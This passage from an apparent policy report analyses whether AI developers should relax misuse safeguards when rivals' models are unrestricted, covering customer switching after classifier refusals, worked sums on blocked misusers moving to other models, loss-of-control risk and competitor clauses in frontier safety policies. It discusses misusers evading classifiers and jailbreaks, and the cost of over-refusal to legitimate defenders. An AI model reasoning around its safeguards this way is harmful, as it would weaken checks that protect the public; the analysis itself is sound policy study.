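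Security researchers had a plausible substitute almost immediately. *Quantitative Analysis* describes a test by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 did better than Claude Code at finding software vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 was also much less likely to refuse. Hugging Face met all the conditions for switching when it was investigating a breach, because its requests were blocked, GLM-5.2 could do the work, and it had strong reason not to wait. Other companies might have found the move harder, since Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open-weight models and knows them unusually well.

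Biologists had a harder choice. GLM-5.2 refused them less often, but a laboratory planning an experiment needs correct answers, and CAISI's test hadn't measured accuracy. OpenAI's models had their own restrictions, so switching to them might not have helped. By August, many biologists could stay with Anthropic and use Opus 5, which had no biology fallback.

Trusted access could keep such customers by removing the safeguards that get in their way, as it did for Glasswing partners using Mythos 5. An approved security firm then loses its main reason to move to an unrestricted model. The firm can also get something that a rival's ordinary customers can't, which might make it more loyal.

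How much a developer gains from vetting a customer for trusted access depends on how much the customer spends. Suppose vetting costs $5,000 and approval removes a 10% chance that the customer will leave. For a security company paying $500,000 a year, vetting saves $50,000 in expected revenue. For a freelance tester paying $2,000 a year, vetting loses money even if she would certainly have left without it. A developer that thinks only about revenue will therefore offer trusted access to large organisations and leave out many students, freelancers and small laboratories. Anthropic had public-safety reasons for starting with organisations that maintain critical software, but those organisations also tended to be large.

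Trusted access is less valuable if customers can't count on it. The June order also cut vetted defenders off from Mythos 5 for about two weeks, and a security team responding to an attack can't wait that long. Even an approved customer therefore has good reason to keep a copy of an open-weight model, and a vetted customer outside the US had even more reason.

Anthropic could measure how well trusted access retains customers by comparing spending by approved applicants with spending by similar applicants still waiting for a decision. If both groups continued to spend the same amount, the programme would be doing little to retain customers, though it might still help defenders.

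### Do customers prefer a cautious supplier?

Restrictions might also attract customers. A hospital or a bank might pay more for a model from a company known for turning down dangerous work, and this trust premium would offset some of the cost of the restrictions.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 offers a partial test of whether customers switch. The dispute was about the company's limits on how its models could be used, not a capability threshold, but customers could still see that Anthropic was willing to risk a large government contract.

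Businesses did buy a lot more Claude in those months. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) found that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose from 16.7% to 19.5% in January. By April it had reached 34.4%, passing OpenAI's share for the first time, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. April's gain was 3.8 points, so the share must have been about 30.6% in March. That means it rose about 11 points over February and March, twice as fast per month as in January.

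If the dispute won Anthropic customers, the figures might look like this. But they might look the same if businesses simply liked its products. Anthropic's growth had started well before the dispute, and VentureBeat (2026) describes the April result as the end of a yearlong surge. OpenAI's share fell by less than a point in February and March, so there was no sign of a large boycott. Its sharper drop, 2.9 points, came in April. (Ramp changed its method the next month, so much of the apparent jump from 34.4% in April to 41% in May is not growth.)

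A business's trust in a supplier can also mean that it expects the supplier to protect its data, give correct answers or keep the service running, none of which requires a biology classifier. On Vercel in June, Anthropic took at least 72% of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and app building, where mistakes have serious consequences. This is good evidence that customers trusted Claude to do the work, but weak evidence that they valued Anthropic's caution about misuse.

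Customers who offer a model to the public probably have the most reason to value misuse safeguards. A bank whose chatbot helped someone write ransomware would be embarrassed, so it might prefer a supplier that blocks such requests. A law firm using Claude to review contracts benefits much less from the same safeguard. Its partners may approve of Anthropic's policy, but they have little reason to pay extra for it.

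Caution can damage a developer's reputation too. During the suspension, users of the forum Hacker News compared Anthropic to a company that warns that doomsday devices are too dangerous while advertising its own as the best available. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, sympathy for Anthropic faded over the following weeks, and some users nicknamed the returning model "Feeble". But Fable 5's volume on Vercel recovered in the same month, so angry posts were a poor predictor of what paying customers would do.

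### Separating safeguards from everything else

The spending figures make a sudden mass departure from Anthropic over the summer very unlikely, but they don't rule out slower growth. Anthropic took about 65% of Vercel's spending both before Fable 5's launch and after its return, but it might have taken 70% with a less sensitive classifier. That difference would be worth a lot of money, but it wouldn't appear in the figures as a loss.

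Price changes make later months harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic announced price cuts in the weeks around August, just as Anthropic was reducing false positives in biology. Median AI spending by the top 1% of businesses in Ramp's data fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205 per employee. Ramp attributes the fall to cheaper tokens, summer holidays and companies setting less expensive models as the default, and doubts that open-weight models were responsible. Any increase in biologists' use of Fable 5 that month could have come from lower prices or from fewer false positives.

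Anthropic could separate the effect of prices from that of the classifier by comparing biologists with, say, economists. Both groups faced the same prices, but the August revision cut fallbacks mainly for people asking about biology. If biologists' use of Fable 5 rose by 30% and economists' by 10%, the extra 20 percentage points would be a reasonable estimate of the usage lost to the old classifier. The same method would work for July's stricter cyber classifier, comparing Rust programmers with programmers in a less affected language.

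That would still not show where the missing usage had gone. A routing service such as Vercel's is better placed to find out because it handles requests to many developers' models. Vercel could check whether teams that receive a refusal from Fable 5 send more work to GLM or Kimi over the next hour than similar teams that didn't get one. If the increase lasts for months, Anthropic has lost business because of the safeguard, but it has lost very little if the teams go back to Claude for their next task.

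Customers may also be more willing to switch now than they were in the summer. When Fable 5 returned in July, the best open-weight models were still well behind it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November, is much closer to the best closed models in general work, so a customer annoyed by a classifier now gives up less by leaving.

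## The marginal-risk argument against restricting alone

Misusers can get hold of Kimi K3.1 Pro as easily as customers can, and the model never refused a request in AISI's network tests. A developer that keeps classifiers on its own model might well ask what they still achieve. Its reasoning could run like this:

1. A rival's model gives the same dangerous help as mine, without the safeguards.
2. The people my safeguards block will use the rival's model instead.
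3. My safeguards therefore barely lower the total risk.
4. So I may relax them.

A developer's safeguards do little good if a rival's model is just as dangerous and misusers will move to it. Whether both conditions hold is a question of fact. But concluding that the developer may relax its safeguards also requires assuming that it is responsible only for the risk it adds to what others already pose.

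### An idea from the debate over open models

In AI policy, judging a model by the risk it adds became common during the debate about open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, describes an early policy brief that suggested comparing open models with closed models or with older technology. For example, a language model that explains how a dangerous virus spreads adds little risk if Wikipedia gives the same explanation.

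Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a six-step procedure. An analyst names the threat and the people who might carry it out, estimates how much of that harm already happens without open models, and describes existing defences. The analyst then asks what open models add, how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and which assumptions the answer depends on. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six hadn't shown that open models made things worse, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

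The procedure can lead to different conclusions for different harms. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk from fake sexual images of real people considerable, because open models made such images much easier to produce and nobody had a good defence. The method still works, although the models of 2026 have made the cybersecurity finding out of date.

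They also listed the procedure's limits. It can't determine whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits against the risk, and it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet. It can show that several companies need to coordinate, but it doesn't make them coordinate. That last limit matters a great deal here, because a developer that relaxes its safeguards because of a marginal-risk estimate treats its rivals' conduct as fixed.

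### Two baselines, two answers

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) use "pre-AI" for a fixed baseline, such as 2023 technology, and "post-AI" for one that includes the most dangerous models already available.

Suppose an amateur attacker had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success in 2023. A rival's model raises this to 10 in 1,000, and a new model would raise it to 11 in 1,000. Measured against the post-AI baseline, the increase is 1 in 1,000, which is the effect of the new model alone. Measured against the pre-AI baseline, it is 10 in 1,000, which is the combined effect of both models. Both figures are correct, but a developer that reports only the smaller one could keep releasing models long after the total risk had become unacceptable.

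Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They recommend that developers state their baseline clearly, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

A fixed baseline has its own faults. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. If most companies defend their networks better in 2026 than they did in 2023, a comparison with 2023 mixes the model's effect with that of the better defences.

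A baseline without AI hardly makes sense for some dangers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of an attack without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. This can work for ransomware, which has a long history, but a model escaping its developer's control has no equivalent from before AI.

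California has set a baseline for marginal risk in law. SB 53, its 2025 act on large AI developers, excludes from "catastrophic risk" any risk from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). (A foundation model is a general-purpose model such as Claude or Kimi.) A developer can therefore discount information that is already in a textbook, but not information that is available only from a rival's chatbot.

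### What a developer would have to establish

In the marginal-risk argument, the baseline is a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI set out what a developer must show before claiming that matching a competitor's weaker safeguards does no harm.

A developer making the marginal-risk argument must show that the competitor's model has crossed the capability threshold. Developers have trouble determining this even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A competitor's announcements may exaggerate what its model can do, or rely on tests that aren't comparable to the developer's own. Open weights make the claim easier to check because anyone can download the model and test it, so AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro are better evidence than a press release.

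The developer must also show that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Two companies can reach the same level of protection by different methods, and Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards. Bias may also lead a company to overrate its own measures and underrate a competitor's, especially when that conclusion would save it money. The comparison is again simpler if the competitor's model is open-weight, since users can remove its safeguards.

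Finally, the developer must show that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. To do that, it has to decide how large an increase is meaningful, which safeguards to relax and how far. For misuse, Williams and colleagues name three conditions that would have to hold for the risk to stay the same, assuming that the two models are equally capable:

- **Awareness.** Misusers know that the unrestricted model exists and can help them.
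- **Easy switching.** They can move to it with little trouble.
- **No gain from using several models.** Access to two unrestricted models is no more useful than access to one.

Williams and colleagues question the conditions about awareness and easy switching. Awareness has probably grown since they wrote in October 2025, because newspapers have covered Chinese open-weight models and their hacking abilities at length. But many people have heard only of the most famous chatbots, and relaxing the safeguards on one of those would make dangerous help available to people who would not have looked for it. Williams and colleagues also think the condition about several models is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths and can do more harm in combination than any one alone.

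The assumption of equal capability also often fails. A developer's best model usually has no open-weight equal for some months after its release. The argument is weakest at launch and gets stronger as alternatives catch up, so it is a better reason to loosen safeguards on an older model than to launch a new one without them.

### A hundred would-be misusers

How much one developer's safeguards reduce misuse depends on how many blocked users switch to another model. Suppose 100 people want a model's help with a cyberattack. Sixty start with a well-known model that has safeguards, and 40 start with an equally capable model that has none. The safeguards stop 48 of the 60. Of those 48, 24 move to the unrestricted model and 24 give up.

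The people who get help are the 40 who started on the unrestricted model, the 12 who got past the safeguards and the 24 who moved, or 76 in total. Without the safeguards, all 100 would have got help. Other switching rates give these results:

| Share of blocked misusers who move | People who get help |
|---|---|
| None | 52 |
| A quarter | 64 |
| Half | 76 |
| Three quarters | 88 |
| All | 100 |

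The restriction achieves nothing only if every blocked misuser switches. For it to stop fewer than five of the 100, about nine in ten of the blocked misusers would have to switch. So a developer making this argument has to show that nearly all of them would switch, not just that they could.

Counting the people who give up after a refusal may exaggerate the benefit, though, because they are probably the least determined. Suppose each of the 24 who give up had a 1% chance of carrying out a serious attack, and each of the other 76 has a 5% chance. The restriction then lowers the expected number of serious attacks from 4.04 to 3.8. It keeps 24% of the misusers from getting help but prevents only about 6% of the expected attacks.

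In biology the bias could be in the opposite direction. A beginner might depend completely on a model that a trained virologist might not need. If beginners are the ones who give up when a model is restricted, the restriction could prevent a disproportionate share of the harm.

The restriction also reduces the danger more if the unrestricted model is weaker. Suppose an attacker using the weaker model is half as likely to succeed, so each person using it counts for half as much. Without safeguards, the total danger is 60 plus half of 40, or 80. If the safeguards block 48 people and all of them move to the weaker model, the total is 12 plus half of 88, or 56. That is a 30% reduction, even though all 100 people still get some help.

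When restrictions push people towards open-weight models, the closed developer can no longer watch them, a drawback these sums leave out. If a company would have caught many attackers by letting them continue under observation, blocking them could be a mistake. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that closed developers could reliably spot attackers, because looking for software flaws is not in itself misuse.

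### Harms that add up

Users' ability to switch to a rival's model matters only when they are seeking dangerous help. Accidents also happen to people who weren't seeking it, and a rival's weak safeguards do nothing to protect them.

Suppose two companies each have ten million users. One company's chatbot gives advice that seriously harms 10 of its users a year, and the other's harms 100. If the first company relaxes its safeguards to match the second, the total harmed each year rises from 110 to 200. Williams and colleagues give worsening mental health and bad medical advice as examples of harms that are likely to grow with the number of people exposed.

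Loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it, adds up in a similar way. If two models each carry an independent 1% risk, the chance that at least one escapes control is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99), or 1.99%. The second developer has added 0.99 percentage points, almost the whole risk of its own model. Williams and colleagues think the true figure could be higher, because escaped models might share code or make each other's behaviour worse.

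The LessWrong essay *Marginal risk is BS* makes the moral point with a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If its managers learn of another laboratory that is just as careless, their own conduct is no more acceptable than before. (Williams and colleagues note that people sometimes do reason about marginal risk in virus research, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus may add relatively little. But that research is under strict regulatory oversight, which frontier AI is not.)

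Adding developers' risks together can overstate the danger, as conceded in a footnote to the essay, because developers use similar technology and their risks are linked. If two companies use the same method, and the only risk is a 1% chance that this method is unsafe, then either both models go wrong or neither does. The total risk stays at 1%. For two real models with a 1% risk each, the total is probably between 1% and 1.99%.

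Adding the developers' risks together also becomes inaccurate when disaster is already likely. A commenter on the essay imagined developers who each have an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, with only a 10% chance that the first to succeed has made it safe. With two such developers, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%. A third raises it to 89.3%, an increase of less than three points, because catastrophe was already so likely. Counting that small increase in the third developer's favour would be perverse. The essayist replied that adding the risks is more accurate when they are small.

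These points don't justify keeping a biology classifier that misusers can easily get around. But a developer that drops the classifier because of a rival can't also use the rival as an excuse to skip checking whether its own model obeys instructions.

### How small increases accumulate

Suppose developers agree that each new model may be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available. Ten releases that each use the full allowance would comply with the rule but raise the risk to about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰). With several companies releasing models every few months, that could take about a year.

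A stricter limit on the risk each release adds doesn't help much if releases come more often. Twenty releases that each raise risk by 5% multiply it by about 2.7. The LessWrong essay notes that a developer can keep its marginal risk low by moving at the same pace in smaller steps, and that total risk grows faster with more developers. If ten companies each raise total risk by 1% a month, it more than triples in a year.

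*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It calls judging an open-weight release against the developer's previous one bad policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents marginal risk as one approach to open-weight models, but also warns that small increases in risk can become substantial over time.

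Williams and colleagues also describe a sudden version. If one company releases a model with three times the risk of any other, every company that benchmarks itself against competitors can immediately accept the same level of risk, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

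Comparing a new system with existing ones does not have to allow increases in risk that compound. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. An AI developer could adopt the same principle, but it would have to compare its model with good current practice rather than the most reckless release it could find.

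The danger doesn't have to grow, even with a 10% allowance. If better defences cut it by 10% between releases, the two changes almost cancel out, since 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. Software companies that fix flaws quickly might keep up for a while. In biology, it is much harder to see what would improve that fast.

### When each company cites the other

Open-weight and closed developers can each use the other's models to justify their own releases. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, an open release adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere, and the releases that most need intensive evaluation are those more capable than the best closed models. Closed developers, in turn, can cite open-weight models to argue that their own safeguards achieve little.

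Suppose an open-weight developer publishes a model, arguing that a closed model can already do the same things. The closed developer then removes its classifiers, arguing that anyone can download the open-weight model. Someone seeking dangerous help, who previously could get it from neither company, can now get it from both, though each company says it added almost no risk.

In the earlier example with two identical firms, one firm restricting alone prevented 10% of the harm, and both restricting together prevented 90%. If each firm assumes that the other won't restrict, each credits its own safeguards with preventing 10%, for a total of 20%. The missing risk is the other 70%, which neither firm counts because preventing it requires both to restrict.

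The open-weight developer made the first mistake by comparing what the two models could do instead of what a misuser could get from them. Tests run without classifiers, such as AISI and CAISI's comparison of Kimi K3 with US models, measure only what the models can do. Kapoor and colleagues make the related point that a comparison between an open and a restricted release has to examine the restricted release's defences. If a simple jailbreak gets past a closed model's classifiers, the open-weight developer has a much better case.

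Neither side can currently settle the matter by measurement. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

### Shared blame in court

After an attack, a company could use the marginal-risk argument as a legal defence, claiming that the attacker would have got the same help elsewhere. Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and the defence might work under that test.

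Williams and colleagues use an analogy to explain the problem. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, none of which protects him, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even if that owner's mine had taken precautions. If a court accepted this defense from all five, nobody would be liable for his death. Some legal systems therefore set the but-for test aside when several parties contribute to one harm, and hold each party liable.

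Two AI companies could be in the mine owners' position if an attacker used both their models and either alone would have been enough. A company that had relaxed its safeguards might be worse off than one that never had any, because it had acknowledged the risk by adopting them and could no longer call the harm unforeseeable. That could also discourage a company from conceding a threshold. Williams and colleagues consider this legal risk real in principle but leave the full legal analysis to others.

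Liability can also give a company reason to keep safeguards that do little for the public. In the example with 100 misusers, removing the safeguards raises the number who get help from 76 to 100, an increase of about a third. But the company itself would help 60 misusers instead of 12, including those who would have moved to its rival, so its exposure to lawsuits could grow fivefold.

### The case for relaxing, at full strength

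The argument is most persuasive in cybersecurity, where safeguards also hinder defenders. *Cybersecurity: Let's Not Tie Defenders' Hands*, from the think tank CEPA, advises policymakers to assume that sophisticated attackers will get capable models whatever the rules are, and to focus on whether defenders can get them too. It says that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers and at worst put defenders at a disadvantage. It also quotes the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger, who observes that the first steps of attacking and defending a network look exactly the same.

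Some governments may have reached a similar view. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes an attack in which the victim had less access to capable tools than the attacker, because the attacking model's operator had switched off the model's restrictions internally. The firm's *Examining Anthropic's Proposals for Regulating Open AI Models* concludes that restricting the defender's tools brings a safety gain "close to zero" against a state, an insider or a laboratory running tests with refusals disabled, and that it has a real downside. Luta Security, a security company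 with an interest in unrestricted tools, complains that Fable 5's July classifier slowed defenders down, since they spend their days on routine coding and debugging.

If these critics are right, a restriction can raise the total risk. Suppose a classifier stops no attackers, because they all use something else, but delays the repair of a hospital's software by a week. The hospital is then exposed to attack for an extra week. Trusted access reduces this problem only for the defenders who have it.

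Most real cases will be less extreme, and in those a little protection may still be worth a lot of inconvenience. Suppose a classifier screens a million security requests, 100 of them malicious and each from a different attacker. It stops 80 of the attackers and wrongly flags 200,000 harmless requests. Each false positive costs somebody $20 in lost time, for a total of $4 million. Each attacker who gives up spares the public $1 million in expected damage.

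If half of the 80 blocked attackers move to another model, the other 40 give up, and the restriction prevents $40 million of damage. If 95% move, the restriction breaks even, because the four who give up would have caused $4 million of damage, which equals the restriction's cost. If 99% move, it loses more than $3 million. If false positives cost $100 each, perhaps because they interrupt people who are repairing live systems, the restriction breaks even when 75% move.

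A developer can't justify relaxing its safeguards just by showing that most misusers would switch to another model. It also needs to know how much harm the remaining few would do and how much the false positives hinder legitimate users. For biological weapons, where a single success could kill thousands, a restriction might be worth having even if almost every misuser could get around it.

The developer will tend to find the argument more convincing than the public should, because its customers bear the $4 million while most of the $40 million goes to outsiders.

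### Do misusers switch as readily as customers?

Easy switching makes a restriction both expensive and ineffective, since customers leave and misusers find help elsewhere. If switching is hard, the restriction is cheap and effective. But this assumes that customers and misusers behave alike, and there are two other possibilities:

| | Misusers switch easily | Misusers rarely switch |
|---|---|---|
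| Customers switch easily | Expensive and ineffective | Expensive but effective |
| Customers rarely switch | Cheap but ineffective | Cheap and effective |

Most of Anthropic's business customers stayed over the summer, which suggests that its safeguards belong in the bottom row but doesn't show which column is right.

Misusers are likely to switch more readily than legitimate users. A programmer whose request is blocked by a classifier can still use the model for other tasks, but a criminal who wants only ransomware has no reason to stay. He also has no contract, no lawyers who must approve a new supplier and no colleagues to retrain.

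A lone amateur may have trouble switching to another model. A company can pay engineers to set up an open-weight model, but he may not know how. In biology, he may also be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar model's answers are right. Experienced hackers have few of these problems, so a restriction probably holds back beginners much better than it holds back professionals.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 after US models blocked its requests, which resembled an attacker's. This is the closest thing to a test of what a determined user would do. A skilled criminal gang could presumably switch too, but Hugging Face's expertise makes the case poor evidence of what amateurs could do.

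Developers can't tell from their own records what banned users do next. When Anthropic bans an account, it can see that the requests have stopped, but not whether the sender gave up or downloaded GLM-5.3. Investigators who recover an attacker's computer could record which models the attacker used, whether a restricted model had refused first, and how long it took to find a replacement. A few dozen such cases would give a rough idea of how many skilled attackers switch models, though they would not include people who gave up after the first refusal.

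## How companies' safety policies respond to rivals

A developer must decide how strict to be when a rival is less strict, even though it can't see where the misusers it blocks go. Several companies have partly decided this in advance by adopting a competitor clause, which makes their safeguards depend on what rivals do. The clause applies after a trigger, such as a rival releasing a dangerous model, and usually lets the company weaken its safeguards. It may also set conditions, such as requiring the company to announce the change.

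### From an emergency exception to a footnote

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Williams and Freund, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

Anthropic's 2023 policy made one exception for the conduct of others. The company could loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI would help to stop the danger. It would have to consult governments and, as far as possible, explain its decision publicly. An ordinary competitor with weak classifiers fell far short of this condition.

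In October 2024, Anthropic added a much broader exception in a footnote. It applied if another frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, because it would add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and work hard to persuade the US government to regulate.

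The opening summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures keep the risk acceptable. Someone who read only the summary would think the commitment applied regardless of what rivals did.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Since its April 2025 revision, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

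Outsiders can check whether a rival has released a model. But Anthropic's footnote also covered rivals that were about to pass a threshold, so the company could have acted on its own forecast.

Suppose OpenAI's classifiers stop 90% of dangerous biology requests, and a rival's new model stops only 20%. If OpenAI only had to stay more protective than the rival, it could drop to 21%. The condition about overall risk is much stricter, because OpenAI would have to estimate how many blocked misusers would move to the rival, and nobody has good data on that. Under an honest reading, OpenAI could therefore rarely relax its safeguards very far, but it decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

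Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework set no specific trigger for responding to rivals. It said that some protections have much less value to society unless all relevant developers adopt them, presented these protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and left open whether Google DeepMind would adopt them if others did not. This reasoning makes most sense for weight security, since securing one company's weights achieves little if a thief can steal an equally capable model elsewhere. But the framework set no limit on how far Google DeepMind could depart from the recommendations, and rivals couldn't tell what they would have to do to keep Google DeepMind's protections in place.

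### Rivals inside the threshold

Meta considered rivals' models at an earlier stage, when deciding whether its own model was dangerous enough to need action. Under its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta couldn't reduce the risk enough. This rule would not apply if a competitor's model already made the same attack possible. At a lower tier, Meta would hold back the release of models that gave significant help towards an attack but didn't make the whole attack possible.

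Microsoft and Amazon made milder comparisons in their 2025 frameworks. Microsoft considered how much a model added to what existing tools, including open-weight models, could already do. Amazon's threshold for biological and similar weapons counted only help that went beyond publicly available research or tools. If those public tools include open-weight models, every capable open-weight release makes it harder for a new Amazon model to cross the threshold.

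OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards because of a rival, but it would have to announce that it was doing so for that reason. A company whose threshold depends on how its model compares with what is already available has less to explain to the public, because it can conclude that its model hasn't crossed the threshold and so has no change to announce.

### What Anthropic now promises to do alone

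In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced the company's commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. The new policy lists the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do separately from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't.

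Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, requires the company to keep its protections against biological and chemical weapons even if a rival model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, is unrestricted. Anthropic's classifiers must be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The company must also control which trusted users are exempt from them, keep looking for jailbreaks and maintain its security controls. It can change the details, but the new measures must be at least as robust as the old ones.

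The rule sets a minimum for how hard the safeguards are to get around, not how many requests they block. Anthropic could therefore let its biology classifier pass more harmless requests in August, as long as the classifier stayed as hard to get around.

For models that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a novel weapon, Anthropic promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which even well-funded, well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the second-highest of RAND's five levels.

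Anthropic also changed which models count as this dangerous. In February, the threshold covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, the weapons need only be capable of about as much damage as COVID-19, but the model must contribute more by being able to stand in for the experts.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

The competitor clauses are in an appendix to the policy. Two of them depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning it has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

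Anthropic's models would cross this threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They would also cross it if Anthropic observed or expected AI progress at twice the normal pace, with automation plausibly a large part of the cause. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at twice that pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

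In the first scenario, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It must delay development and deployment until it can, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

The second scenario is careful competition, in which Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and must again delay if it can't.

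In the third case, a competitor has introduced a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't have to delay anything.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to finish highly capable models, and one of the rivals has weak safeguards. Anthropic has no clear lead, and not all its competitors are careful. Neither of the appendix's commitments to delay therefore applies, even though developers most need to coordinate in this situation.

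The second scenario requires strong evidence about every competitor, which makes it less likely to apply even when all of them are careful. If Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence about each careful rival, its chance of getting it about all of them would be 64% with two rivals and 41% with four.

Anthropic acknowledges that these commitments are limited and that it often won't know which scenario applies. It also remains free to be more cautious, which it made explicit in April after readers asked for clearer wording. In the current policy, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

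### Risk Reports and marginal risk

If Anthropic goes ahead in such a case, it may have to explain the decision in a Risk Report, an assessment of its models' dangers that it publishes every three to six months. Extra rules apply if it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies continuing partly by its small marginal share of that risk. The report must then compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

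Those last duties resemble the conditions in the 2024 footnote, but the 2026 version adds a check on management by requiring the board and the Trust to approve decisions that rest heavily on marginal risk. This check may be weaker than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as giving the founders and employees together the power to overrule the Trust.

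Anthropic can also avoid the extra rules by finding that the absolute risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the expected harm from known problems is low. All eight are about absolute risk, so none depends on a rival's model being just as dangerous.

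Outside review is especially useful here because a company that finds its own risk low avoids both the comparison with competitors and the board vote. The research nonprofit METR examined the section on automated research, using a private version of the report and other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then.

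The dispute was about a narrow margin. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

The same Risk Report shows that even an unconditional safeguard can fail without pressure from a rival. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the classifiers were off for these contractors for 11 months. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this themselves, so the disclosure is a point in favour of Risk Reports. It is also a reason not to treat a written commitment as proof of what a company does.

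| Policy | Trigger | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Loosen restrictions substantially | Consult governments and make the case publicly if possible |
| Anthropic, 2024–25 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
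| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm the change, avoid a meaningful rise in overall risk, announce it and stay more protective |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some protections | None specified |
| Meta, 2025 | A rival's model already makes the attack possible | Treat its own model as outside the strictest tier | None specified |
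| Microsoft and Amazon, 2025 | Available tools already give similar help | Rate the model as less dangerous | None specified |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high, but Anthropic's marginal share is small | Continue, while keeping its biology and chemistry protections | Publish the comparison and, if it plays a major role, get board and Trust approval |

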